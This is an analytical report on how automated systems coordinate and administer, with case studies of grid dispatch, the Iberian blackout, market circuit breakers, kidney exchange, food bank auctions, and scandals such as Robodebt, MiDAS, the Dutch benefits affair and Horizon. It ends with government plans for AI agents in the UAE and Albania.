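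Governments can make some warning decisions before the next storm. A region and its river authority could agree that when a gauge passes a certain level, software will send a prepared alert to the streets downstream unless a named official stops it within five minutes. Residents would then be warned even if officials were slow to act. Politicians would have to accept in advance that this would cause some false alarms, including unnecessary evacuations of whole towns.

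## Operating records in power grids, markets and public supply

In some existing systems, people agree on a rule in advance and software applies it. Grid operators have used computers to choose power plants for decades, and stock exchanges automatically stop trading when prices fall too far. These systems don't need an LLM. They have more real authority than almost any AI system that researchers have tested, so their records are useful evidence on what makes automated coordination dependable, although those records seldom include a comparison group.

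### Choosing which power plants run

Supply and demand on a power grid have to match at every moment, and a grid operator is responsible for matching them. One such operator, PJM, covers all or part of 13 US states and Washington, D.C. Power plants offer electricity at a price, and PJM uses the cheapest offers first, adding more expensive ones as demand rises.

Suppose a city needs 130 megawatts (MW). Plant A can supply 100 MW at €20 per megawatt-hour, and plant B can supply 100 MW at €50. The cheapest plan runs A at full power and takes the other 30 MW from B, for a total of €3,500 an hour. If the line from A can carry only 80 MW, B has to supply 50 MW, and the total rises to €4,100.

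Anyone can check that no plan is cheaper. If A produces $a$ and B produces the rest, the hourly cost in euros is

$$20a + 50(130 - a) = 6{,}500 - 30a.$$

This falls as $a$ rises, and $a$ can't exceed 80, so the minimum is 4,100. A real grid has thousands of plants and lines, but the software can usually prove in much the same way that its plan is at or very close to the minimum.

The line limit also makes electricity worth different amounts in different places. An extra megawatt-hour next to plant A costs €20, because A has spare capacity, while one in the city costs €50, because it has to come from B. Organised US markets pay plants and charge buyers local prices like these, as *LMPs for (Technically-Inclined) Dummies* (Savitski, 2019) explains. Operators recalculate them every five minutes, according to lecture slides by Ferris (2026).

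If the price were €50 everywhere, plant A would earn €30 above its costs on every extra megawatt-hour and would have a good reason to overload the line. Paying A only €20 removes this conflict between the plant's interests and the operator's instructions. PJM started in 1997 with one price for its whole area, found that it didn't work, and switched to local prices a year later.

Plant owners can still exploit the rule. When the line is full, the city needs 50 MW from B at any price. If B's owner raises its offer to €200, the software has to accept it, and the hourly cost rises to €11,600. US grid operators therefore test whether a plant has this kind of market power and, if it does, can replace its offer with an estimate of its costs. So the system's good record depends on regulators as well as on the calculation.

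### How safety devices spread the Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power completely, in Europe's worst blackout in over 20 years. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing from the association of European grid operators on the official investigation, attributes the blackout to several weaknesses in Spain's voltage control that together let the voltage rise too high.

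Voltage depends partly on reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating current without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage, while lightly loaded lines produce it and raise the voltage. That morning, voltage and power flows on the grid kept swinging up and down, so operators followed a procedure that France and Spain had agreed on for such swings. The procedure calmed them but left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage.

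Power plants disconnect themselves when the voltage gets high enough to damage them. Many Spanish plants had been absorbing reactive power, so each disconnection raised the voltage further for the rest. Around Granada, 355 MW of generation disconnected at 12:32:57. Another 727 MW followed in Badajoz 19 seconds later, and 928 MW across five provinces a second after that. By 12:33:21, the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected too. Restoring power took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to the trade publication Digital Substation.

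Whether such a cascade stops depends heavily on the voltages at which the plants are set to disconnect. Suppose each disconnection raises the voltage by 1.5 kilovolts (kV), and the plants disconnect at 440, 441, 442 kV and so on. When the voltage reaches 440 kV, the first plant disconnects and raises it to 441.5, which disconnects the second, and this continues until every plant has disconnected. If the settings are 2 kV apart instead, the voltage stops at 441.5 kV and only one plant disconnects. The actual settings left little room for error. Spain allowed up to 435 kV on its main lines in normal operation, compared with 420 kV in Portugal, and Digital Substation reports that at least ten disconnections violated the applicable requirements.

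The grid's last automatic defence was designed for shortages of generation. It cuts off some customers, which also lightens the load on the lines. The *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the US research institute EPRI, notes that this can make high voltage worse.

In other places, Spain had too little automation. Its grid has shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, but staff had to switch them on by hand. Operators had disconnected some earlier, when the swings took the voltage too low. At 12:32 only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected, and there was no time to connect the rest. EPRI counted more than a hundred manual switching actions affecting voltage that morning. Iberdrola and Endesa, two utilities that own power plants, paid for EPRI's review, so its emphasis on the grid operator's equipment calls for some caution. However, the official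 panel also lists the manually switched reactors as a cause.

A simple automatic switch on each reactor could have reacted within seconds. A capable AI adviser might have helped earlier, by warning that the procedure for calming the swings would raise the voltage. But it couldn't have changed the rules, which didn't require renewable plants to regulate voltage even though they were able to. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) reports that Spain's grid operator had spotted this gap and was waiting for regulators to approve a fix.

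### Stopping a falling market

Something similar happened in US financial markets on 6 May 2010, during the flash crash. The official staff report, summarized in Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010), traces the crash to a mutual fund that began selling 75,000 stock-index futures, worth about \$4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. The fund's algorithm sold an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

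The algorithm wrongly treated volume as a sign of willing buyers. If 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the algorithm sells about 900 in the next. If fast traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 30,000, it sells 2,700, even though nobody new wants to buy. That day, high-speed trading firms traded over 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds while adding only about 200 to their holdings. The futures price fell more than 5% in under five minutes. The same fund had earlier taken more than five hours to complete a sale of the same size, partly by hand and with attention to price.

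At 2:45:28, the futures exchange's software stopped trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and prices soon began to recover. But many trading firms' own safety systems had meanwhile paused their trading, and some firms withdrew from the stock market altogether. With so few buyers left, some shares traded for a penny. As in Spain, each participant's safety device made sense for its owner but removed something everyone else needed. Unlike a grid operator after a blackout, the exchanges could reverse some of the damage. They later cancelled over 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their earlier values.

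US exchanges also halt the whole stock market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, the index triggered the 7% halt four times.

| Date in March 2020 | Start of halt | Index at close, compared with previous close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.5% |
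| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −5.2% |

The index closed below the 7% level on three of the four days, so the halts didn't stop the decline. But they are meant to give people time to check the news and their own systems, and bad news about a pandemic should lower share prices. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concluded that the halts worked as intended and seemed to calm trading. Exchanges and trading firms wrote it, so they were judging their own system.

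Other research mostly agrees with them. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that prices swung more just after trading resumed, but that buyers returned to the hardest-hit shares. *Circuit breakers and market quality*, which the exchanges' trade association published, found no sign that traders rushed to sell before a halt. Four halts within eight trading days are still a small sample. China had a much worse experience with a similar rule. It introduced the rule in January 2016, with triggers at 5% and 7%, and dropped it within a week, after the rule had shut the market early on two days. The triggers were so close together that the first halt gave traders a strong reason to sell before the second.

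The American system was partly manual. Staff at the futures exchange heard of each halt on a conference call and then stopped trading by hand. This took about a minute each time, and roughly 4,400 contracts traded during these delays over the four days. The delays did little harm, but a minute could matter a great deal in the AI-driven bank runs that some economists fear.

### Matching kidney donors with patients

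Unlike trading halts, which only have to stop trading, kidney exchange programmes have to find a good plan among millions. Many patients have a relative who would donate a kidney but whose blood or tissue type doesn't match. If each of two such donors can give to the other's relative, both patients can have a transplant. Three patient-donor pairs can also swap in a circle. With 250 pairs, there are about 5.1 million possible three-way swaps to check, before considering which can take place together.

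People have to define the best plan for the software, and the right definition isn't obvious. Surgeons usually perform all the operations in a swap at about the same time, because nobody can force a donor to go ahead once their own relative has a kidney. If one transplant fails its final checks, the whole swap may collapse. Suppose each transplant has an 80% chance of passing. A two-way swap then goes ahead 64% of the time and produces 1.28 transplants on average. A three-way swap goes ahead 51% of the time but produces 1.54 transplants on average.

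Britain's programme dealt with this by publishing an order of priorities. The computer scientists David Manlove and Gregg O'Malley described in 2012 how the software applied it. The software first maximised the number of swaps that were either two-way or contained a two-way swap to fall back on. Among those plans, it chose the ones with the most transplants. If several plans remained, it chose between them using a points score for factors such as waiting time. The software calculates the best plan under these rules exactly, but doctors still check every match and patients can refuse, so it works at the approval level.

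The public can also help set the finer priorities. Rachel Freedman and colleagues (2020) asked people to choose between hypothetical patients who differed in age and health, then used the answers to break ties between plans with the same number of transplants. A patient who loses out can then find out which rule was responsible, though not everyone will agree with it.

A central system suits this problem because laboratory tests can provide most of the information it needs. But however good its algorithm is, it can only match the patients that hospitals enter. In the United States, Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues (2019) found that hospitals arranged most exchange transplants among their own patients, which lowered the total number of transplants. A hospital that can match two easy pairs itself has little reason to offer them to a national programme, where they could help patients who are harder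 to match.

### Telexes in Chile and vaccines in the United States

Project Cybersyn was an attempt by Chile's socialist government to manage its state-owned industries by computer. It was supposed to combine a telex network, forecasting software, an economic simulator and a control room, using a single mainframe. In October 1972, truck owners went on strike to bring the economy to a halt. The historian Eden Medina recounts in *Project Cybersyn* that the government used the telex network to find out which roads were open, keep track of its trucks, and send fuel and raw materials where they were most needed. The project's British adviser, Stafford Beer, estimated that the network carried 2,000 messages a day.

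Medina concludes that the network helped the government survive the strike. This shows the value of quick communication but isn't evidence for automatic planning, because people read the messages and decided where to send the trucks. Chile never completed the full system, and the military overthrew the government in September 1973. Fernando Flores, the engineer who had invited Beer to Chile, came to think Cybersyn couldn't solve the country's larger problems, such as inflation, hoarding and a shortage of foreign credit.

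The American government's Tiberius software did a similar job with far more data during the COVID-19 vaccination campaign. Palantir built it, and the Biden administration kept using it, according to FedScoop's *Unusable and unused vaccine systems hinder Biden’s COVID-19 response*. Tiberius combined census figures, vaccine records and data from delivery companies, according to the U.S. Department of War. Sixty-four states, territories and large cities used it to decide where to send their doses.

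Tiberius therefore informed decisions but didn't make them. The federal government divided the early doses by adult population, so a state with 4% of the country's adults got 40,000 of every million doses. This rule could be applied with a calculator, and it avoided an argument about which states deserved more. The software didn't prevent planners from counting doses that weren't yet cleared for release, and in December 2020 more than a dozen states got fewer doses than they had expected as a result. Gustave Perna, the general in charge of distribution, apologised publicly and took responsibility. No one seems to have published a comparison that would show whether Tiberius sped up vaccination.

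### Why food banks replaced their central allocator

The strongest evidence on central allocation comes from Feeding America, a charity that passes donated food to about 210 regional food banks. *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (Prendergast, 2017) describes the queue the charity used until 2005. A food bank ranked higher in the queue if it had received less food per poor person in its area. When a truckload became available, the food bank at the top had four to six hours to accept it. If it refused, the truckload still counted against its place in the queue.

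Feeding America's queue almost perfectly met its objective of allocating food in proportion to need. A food bank with 1% more need got 1.01% more food by weight. But the objective treated every pound of food alike, and Feeding America knew little about the roughly three-quarters of their food that food banks got from other sources. For example, it offered potatoes to the Idaho Food Bank, which already had a warehouse full of them.

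Food banks now bid for truckloads with an internal currency called shares. Feeding America gives out shares in proportion to need, so a food bank in a poor area can spend more. Shares can't be exchanged for money. Twice a day, food banks submit secret bids, and the highest bidder gets the truckload and pays what it bid. That night, Feeding America redistributes the spent shares by need. Small food banks can borrow shares or bid jointly. A food bank can also bid a negative amount, receiving shares for taking a load nobody wants.

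The bids revealed preferences that the central office hadn't guessed. Food banks would give up 49 pounds of fresh produce for one pound of cereal, mainly because they already had plenty of produce. From 2005 to 2011, food banks that concentrated on cheaper items got 66% more of the cheap food than they would have under the old equal mix, and 10% more of the expensive food. This was partly because already well-supplied food banks left many of their shares unspent.

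Prendergast helped to design the system, and the before-and-after comparison has no control group. Supply rose by over 50 million pounds in the first year, but food banks selling their surplus to each other accounted for only about 12 million pounds a year, so other causes may have contributed. The bids also measure what food bank directors wanted, not whether fewer people went hungry. But the auctions still run twice a day, according to Marketplace's *How a market system helps Feeding America distribute food* (2025). As of Prendergast's 2017 account, no food bank had appealed to the committee set up to hear complaints about unfairness. One food bank director who had opposed the idea because he was a socialist became one of its strongest supporters.

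This case counts against a central allocator because the allocator lacked information, not the ability to calculate. Prendergast estimates that an equal mix was close to the best that Feeding America could do with what it knew. A better central formula would have helped somewhat, but far less than bidding did. Any AI system with the same data would have faced the same limit.

An AI system today could have much better data, because it could read every food bank's stock list each morning and see which ones already had potatoes. But if the allocation depended on those lists, a food bank that wanted more cereal would have a reason to underreport its stock. Bidding discourages this, because a food bank that bids high for cereal has fewer shares left for pasta. Stock lists also leave out some things that matter, such as whether a driver is free on Thursday.

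Feeding America still decides centrally how much each area's need counts, and the shares work much like the weights $w_i$ in the antibiotic example. Each food bank then uses its local knowledge to decide how to spend its shares. Prendergast thinks this worked because food arrives constantly, so a food bank that loses today can bid again tomorrow, and because the same food banks take part for years. A ministry could probably distribute gloves and saline this way, but the method would suit a ten-day antibiotic shortage much less well because patients can't wait for the next auction.

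### What made these systems dependable

The systems that worked had a small set of permitted actions. A trading halt can stop a market but can't buy shares, and a kidney-matching program can propose a swap but can't order an operation. They also had an objective that outsiders could read, results that arrived quickly, and some way to handle participants who misreport. Systems that lacked one of these features ran into trouble. PJM's single price gave plants a reason to ignore the grid's limits, and the food bank queue had a clear objective that left out what food banks already had. Spain's plants each followed a simple rule, but nobody had made sure the rules worked together.

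The people affected could also learn what the software would do. Feeding America kept the number of shares in line with the supply of food so that food banks could use past prices to guide their bids, and it let them practise for three months before the first real auction. US exchanges test their market-wide halts four times a year. An LLM-based coordinator would be much harder to rehearse with, because it might respond differently the next time, as the agents in the supply-chain simulations did.

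LLMs also lack a built-in way to prove that a plan is good. A grid operator can show that €4,100 is the lowest possible cost, but an LLM that divides antibiotics by its own judgment can only give reasons, which may sound convincing even when the division is poor. The LLM's objective also comes partly from training that the ministry never saw. Engineers can read a change to the rules of a grid or an exchange and test what it affects, whereas a new version of an LLM may behave differently in undocumented ways.

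Some of these gaps are easier to close than others. An LLM can pass the allocation to the same kind of solver that grid operators use, and ordinary code can block any order above a fixed limit. The LLM would do the work that clerks did in Chile, reading thousands of messages and recording the stock levels and road closures in them. It would be much faster than the clerks, but a misread message could still send a truck to the wrong hospital. A ministry could estimate that risk by having staff read a random sample of the same messages and counting the differences.

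## Case reports of automated administration that caused harm

Robodebt in Australia, MiDAS in the US state of Michigan, the Dutch childcare benefits system and the British Post Office's Horizon accounts each harmed thousands of people during routine administration. Public inquiries, courts and auditors have since worked out what went wrong. None of these systems resembled a current LLM, but their histories show how bad decisions got past the lawyers, judges and managers who should have stopped them.

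### How Robodebt created debts

Australians who work while on benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and by law, each fortnight's benefit depends on what they earned in that fortnight. Tax records show only the total an employer paid over a longer period, often a year. From July 2015 to November 2019, the government spread those totals evenly over the fortnights and compared the results with what people had reported.

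Suppose a woman earns A\$26,000 in half a year, then loses her job and spends the other half on benefits. She correctly reports no income for those 13 fortnights. Averaging over 26 fortnights assigns her A\$1,000 in each of them. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A\$100, the system concludes that the government overpaid her, in dollars, by

$$13 \times 0.5 \times (1{,}000 - 100) = 5{,}850.$$

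A 10% penalty raises the debt to A\$6,435, although she owes nothing. Averaging also understates her income in the fortnights when she worked, but this doesn't cancel the error, because she received no benefit during those weeks.

Officials had used the same tax data for years without this result. According to the Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), a compliance officer used to respond to a mismatch by checking the file, contacting the recipient and, if necessary, asking the employer for details. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year. From September 2016, Robodebt sent 20,000 notices a week, and recipients had to prove that the tax figure was misleading. Some needed payslips from five years earlier, though the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. The department also left its compliance division's phone number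 off the letters to push people online.

In 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law, but the proposal that went to Cabinet didn't mention averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled another department while preparing that proposal, and that a second had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission cleared four other people. It referred nobody for prosecution, partly because key admissions couldn't be used in a criminal trial.

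By January 2017, welfare groups and newspapers had described the false debts in detail. The Ombudsman nevertheless reported that April that the debts the system raised were accurate given the available information, and ministers cited the report against their critics. Some tribunal members ruled that averaging couldn't prove a debt. The Canberra Times reports that the department neither appealed these rulings nor changed its practice, and that in 114 other decisions, tribunal members accepted averaging without examining the relevant law. The government conceded only in 2019, when two recipients took it to the Federal Court.

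In the court's latest ruling, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026) puts the unlawful debts raised against about 433,000 people at A\$1.763 billion or more. The government had collected about A\$751 million of this from 381,000 of them. It refunded the money, paid A\$112 million under a first settlement and must now pay up to A\$475 million more in compensation. Services Australia expects to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, and the first individually assessed payments in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended (*New robodebt class action settlement*).

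The New Daily (2026) puts the total cost to the government above A\$2.4 billion. That figure seems to include the cancelled debts, which the government had no right to collect, so the actual loss was smaller. Still, the savings package that included Robodebt was supposed to save A\$1.7 billion over five years.

### The same mistake in Michigan

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) checked unemployment claims for fraud from October 2013 to August 2015. The state had cut spending after the 2008 financial crisis, and its unemployment agency owed the federal government \$3.8 billion in 2010 (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

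The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". The system took the wages an employer had reported for a three-month quarter and spread them over every week, including weeks when the person had no work. When the result conflicted with the person's claim, it sent out a questionnaire. According to the court, claimants who didn't answer within 10 days online, or 14 on paper, lost by default, and certain multiple-choice answers also led automatically to a finding of fraud.

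Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that 93% of the fraud findings in a first, partial review were wrong. Writers often quote this figure as the system's error rate, but the full review found a lower rate. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) covers 62,784 cases in which people hadn't appealed.

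| How the agency decided the case | Cases | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All cases | 62,784 | about 70% |

In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't meant to cheat. Many might therefore have owed money, but not a fraud penalty, which in Michigan could be four times the overpayment.

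The investigators' record was also poor. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's progress report on cases with staff involvement, states that averaged wages accounted for 72% of reversals. Some investigators may have trusted the computer too much, as people do in experiments on automation bias. But averaging was also the agency's practice, so investigators may have approved the results because they were following a bad rule.

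Claimants' lawyers warned of the problem when they found that the agency couldn't produce evidence for its accusations. The backlog of appeals passed 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17 (2016), and the agency stopped issuing automatic fraud findings that August. Income from penalties and interest probably made the agency slower to look for mistakes. Michigan Public reports that the agency's fund for this money grew from a little over \$3 million in 2011 to about \$155 million in 2016.

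In 2017, the agency said it was refunding more than \$20.8 million. In January 2024, a court approved another \$20 million, but only for about 3,000 people, while Carr counts roughly 40,000 as falsely accused. The State of Michigan (2022) acknowledged that an earlier Michigan Supreme Court decision had reduced the number of people who could claim.

### Full repayment for a small mistake

In the Netherlands, the most damaging rule could have been applied without a computer. Parents received a childcare allowance and had to pay part of the bill themselves. If a family received €10,000 but paid only €900 of its €1,000 share, the tax office could demand the whole €10,000 back, because it read the law as giving nothing to parents who hadn't paid their full share. The highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019.

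From 2013, the Dutch tax office used a risk model to score families' applications for allowances, and staff checked those with high scores. The Dutch data protection authority later found that the model had unlawfully based scores partly on whether applicants were Dutch citizens. NL Times (2020) reports that the tax office also treated incorrectly completed forms as fraud and stopped allowances without giving reasons.

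Tens of thousands of Dutch parents were falsely accused over childcare benefits between 2004 and 2019. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) describes a couple ordered to repay €1,500 a month, more than the mother earned. Their debt grew from €30,000 to €170,000, and the authorities took their two daughters into care. Courts removed 3,104 children from affected families, although some might have been removed anyway.

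A lawyer for some of the parents had challenged the tax office for years. In 2017, both the national ombudsman and one of the tax office's own lawyers concluded that the office had treated families wrongly, but managers disregarded their lawyer's advice. Journalists and two members of parliament kept asking questions, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”* (2024) summarises a later parliamentary inquiry, which blamed the cabinet, parliament, the tax authority and the courts.

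The government then offered affected parents at least €30,000 each. To avoid treating parents with suspicion again, it kept the first check simple, and as a result it also paid parents who weren't victims. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) cites a newspaper investigation that found at least 20,000 such payments. At €30,000 each, that would come to €600 million.

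### When the accounts were wrong

Software errors mattered most in the Horizon case. From 1999, the Post Office used Horizon, a system supplied by Fujitsu, to keep its branches' accounts. Self-employed sub-postmasters ran most of the branches. If Horizon showed more cash than a branch had in its safe, the Post Office generally made the sub-postmaster pay the difference.

In 2015, a sub-postmaster in Dalmellington, Scotland, was recording a transfer of £8,000 when the screen froze. She pressed the key several more times, and Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, recorded the transfer four times. Her branch then appeared to hold £32,000, leaving a false shortfall of £24,000. The High Court found in 2019 that this and other bugs could cause shortfalls, and that staff at Fujitsu, Horizon's supplier, could change branch accounts remotely.

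More than 900 people were prosecuted between 1999 and 2015, mostly by the Post Office, on evidence from its Horizon accounting system. Others paid thousands of pounds from their savings to cover losses that hadn't happened. The public inquiry's first volume, published in July 2025, found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal.

Sub-postmasters complained from the start. One of them, Alan Bates, lost his branch in 2003 after refusing to accept unexplained shortfalls, and *Computer Weekly* published seven such cases in 2009. The helpline had told some callers that nobody else had the problem. In 2013, a barrister warned the Post Office that its expert witness from Fujitsu had failed to tell courts about known bugs, but the Post Office continued to defend most of the convictions. In 2024, Parliament passed a law that overturned hundreds of them. By June 2025,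 the government had paid more than £1 billion to over 7,300 people.

### Who had to prove what

In all four cases, authorities treated an official record as true until the accused person disproved it. This reversed burden of proof was hardest on people who lacked the documents, as in Australia, or who couldn't inspect the system, as in Britain. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and the Post Office held most of that evidence.

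Robodebt treated silence as an admission of debt, which made things worse. In its 2015 pilots, only about 40% of recipients made contact. Suppose a system flags 1,000 people, 300 of whom owe money, and 40% of both groups reply. Of the 600 who don't reply, 180 owe money and 420 don't. If the system raises a debt against all 600, 70% of those debts are false, the same proportion as among everyone flagged. Silence would be evidence of a debt only if people who owed nothing were more likely to reply, and many of the letters went to old addresses.

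The systems were given very different amounts of authority. MiDAS could find someone guilty of fraud without human approval, while the Dutch model only flagged people for investigation. Horizon had no formal power to decide anything, but sub-postmasters went to prison after prosecutors relied on its figures. A government that lets AI keep the official record therefore gives it considerable authority, even if people make every decision.

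### Which faults would better AI have fixed?

| Case | Faults in the software | Faults in law or policy | Faults in management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Sometimes deleted reported income or counted an employer's payments twice | Averaging conflicted with benefit law | Officials concealed legal advice and disregarded tribunal rulings |
| MiDAS | Treated missing replies and some multiple-choice answers as fraud | The agency averaged wages and charged heavy penalties | Most cases had no human check |
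| Dutch benefits | Risk model used citizenship | Small mistakes led to full repayment | The tax office gave no reasons and set warnings aside |
| Horizon | Bugs created false shortfalls | Courts presumed that the computer was right | The Post Office withheld evidence of bugs |

The division isn't exact, since programmers built MiDAS's automatic findings to carry out a policy. But only the Horizon case depended on software that miscalculated. Robodebt would have created the woman's false debt even if its code had no bugs.

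More capable AI would probably have helped most with Horizon. A system that read every branch's transaction logs and helpline calls might have detected that identical transfers kept appearing seconds apart. In Michigan, an LLM could have asked claimants which weeks they had worked and read their explanations before anyone accused them of fraud. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Royal Commission's description of Robodebt as a rigid set of business rules. A current model given the law and the woman's employment dates would very likely find that her debt was false.

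The Australian government's lawyers had identified the main problem before Robodebt began. An AI system that raised the same objection could have stopped the scheme only if someone had been willing to act on it or the system had the power to refuse. Officials who wanted the scheme to continue could also have used AI to defend it. In 2017, they relied on in-house legal advice that cited no legislation or case law in support of income averaging, and an LLM could have written a much more convincing version within minutes.

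AI would have helped least with the Dutch repayment rule, and could have made its effects worse. GPT-5's consistency in the experiments on judging is an advantage only when the rule is acceptable. A system that applied full repayment consistently would have found more families with small mistakes, and sooner. Overworked staff who miss cases or quietly make exceptions limit the harm from a bad rule, though unfairly, because not everyone gets a sympathetic official.

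Publishing the rules would have been an easier safeguard. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended making the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available to independent experts, and giving a body the power to audit them. Welfare groups could have worked through an example of the scheme's income averaging in an afternoon. If an LLM made the decisions, auditors would instead have to test it on cases with known answers.

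### What scandals leave out

Governments hold inquiries mainly into disasters, so we can't use these four cases to estimate a failure rate or to conclude that every feature they share is dangerous. For example, several countries send taxpayers a pre-filled return and treat it as correct unless the taxpayer changes it. This also puts the burden of correcting errors on the citizen, but it causes much less trouble because the figures are recent and are usually the ones the law requires.

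Comparisons within a single case are more informative. Australia used the same tax data under the same benefit law before and after 2015, and the large wave of false debts came only after it stopped verifying mismatches. This is good evidence against averaging income without verification, though not against data-matching. In Michigan, 85% of decisions made without investigators were reversed, compared with 44% of those made with them. This suggests that investigators helped, but the agency didn't assign cases to them at random, so part of the gap may exist because they received easier cases.

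Manual administration also produces many errors. In the year to September 2016, after Michigan had ended automatic fraud findings, judges reversed or changed 41% of the agency decisions they reviewed. Most people don't appeal, and those who do often have good reason, so the overall error rate was probably much lower. If one decision in ten reached a judge and all the others were right, the error rate would be about 4%. Federal audits of random samples, which are a better guide, found that roughly 10% to 13% of unemployment payments across the United States were improper in the years before the pandemic, although many of those errors came from claimants or employers rather than staff.

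An automated system can make fewer mistakes per case than human officers and still harm more people, because it handles more cases. Suppose officers review 20,000 files a year and get 20% wrong, which is 4,000 mistakes. A system that handles 20,000 files a week would need an error rate below about 0.4% to make fewer mistakes in a year. It would also find more genuine overpayments, so its value doesn't depend only on the number of errors. But that number determines how many people need a phone line, a lawyer or a tribunal hearing, and neither Australia nor Michigan had prepared for so many.

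A scandal can also lead an agency to guard against only one kind of error. During the pandemic, Michigan's unemployment agency removed fraud controls from MiDAS, according to an audit described by Bridge Michigan. The director at the time was a lawyer who had earlier helped people fight the system's false accusations. Bridge Michigan reports that at least \$3.9 billion of the \$39 billion in payments was improper. Some loss was probably unavoidable, because in 2020 the agency had to quickly pay millions of people who had suddenly lost their jobs. An agency that automates such decisions should investigate random samples of the claims it pays and the claims it refuses, and publish both error rates.

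## Government use of AI agents and the limits of human supervision

Robodebt and MiDAS each automated one kind of decision. Some governments now want to hand AI agents a much larger share of their work, and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Albania have made the boldest announcements. As of early December 2026, neither seemed to have published any measurement of how well an agent makes official decisions, and it was doubtful whether Albania's agent made such decisions at all.

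### Half a government in two years

In April 2026, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the UAE's prime minister, announced a plan to convert half of the federal government to AI agents within two years. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* describes the aim as "autonomous execution and decision-making", and the prime minister spoke of AI that can run a series of actions "without human intervention". Taken literally, these statements describe the highest level of delegation. Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister of cabinet affairs, chairs the task force in charge of the plan. The government promised to train all federal employees and to introduce agents in phases, assessing their performance as it goes.

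It isn't clear what "half" means. Official statements refer to half of "sectors and services" in one place and half of "processes and services" in another. Suppose a ministry offers ten services, and licence renewals make up 90% of its cases. Automating only renewals would convert a tenth of its services but 90% of its cases. Automating five rarely used services would meet the target but convert at most 10% of its cases.

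The government will assess ministers and directors general partly on how quickly they put the new standards into practice. A minister who pauses a pilot because it makes too many mistakes may therefore look worse than one who never counted the mistakes. The government could reduce this problem by also assessing ministers on error rates that someone else measures.

Most of the visible progress has been preparation. In May the team was still identifying requirements and mechanisms, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI*. In August more than 100 federal officials attended a workshop, which *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026) describes as the operational start. That report also quotes Huda Al Hashimi, a senior official, as saying "Human leads, AI enables", which is hard to reconcile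 with April's language about operating without human intervention. In mid-October the minister for AI, Omar Al Olama, still described the 50% figure as a goal for the next two years, according to خليل (2026), in *عمر العلماء*.

The Cabinet approved a detailed strategy in late November. *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) lists its targets, which include training 80,000 federal employees, cutting the time government operations take by at least half, and improving the quality and accuracy of outputs by 90%. A service that is already right 95% of the time can't become 90% more accurate. If the target means 90% fewer errors, that service's error rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.5%, and confirming this would require first measuring how often officials are wrong now.

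The government has also signed up 17 partners for FedAI, a shared system that gives ministries access to AI tools. *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI* (Ata, 2026) reports that nine companies will support the training. The Cabinet also approved an assistant called Mira, due in March 2027. Sky News Arabia's *مجلس الوزراء برئاسة محمد بن راشد يعتمد "ميره" المساعد الشخصي الحكومي* (2026) describes it as the single, exclusive platform for UAE government services. Dubai has a separate programme that will assess hundreds of possible uses of agents across 33 government entities, according to The National's *Dubai launches agentic AI accelerator to transform public-facing government services* (2026).

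### What has Diella decided?

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI system called Diella as a "minister". *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (Tirana Times, 2025) reports that Diella was to oversee all public procurement, and that Rama promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption". *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026) reports that Albania's information society agency had first built Diella as a chatbot, using technology from Microsoft and OpenAI.

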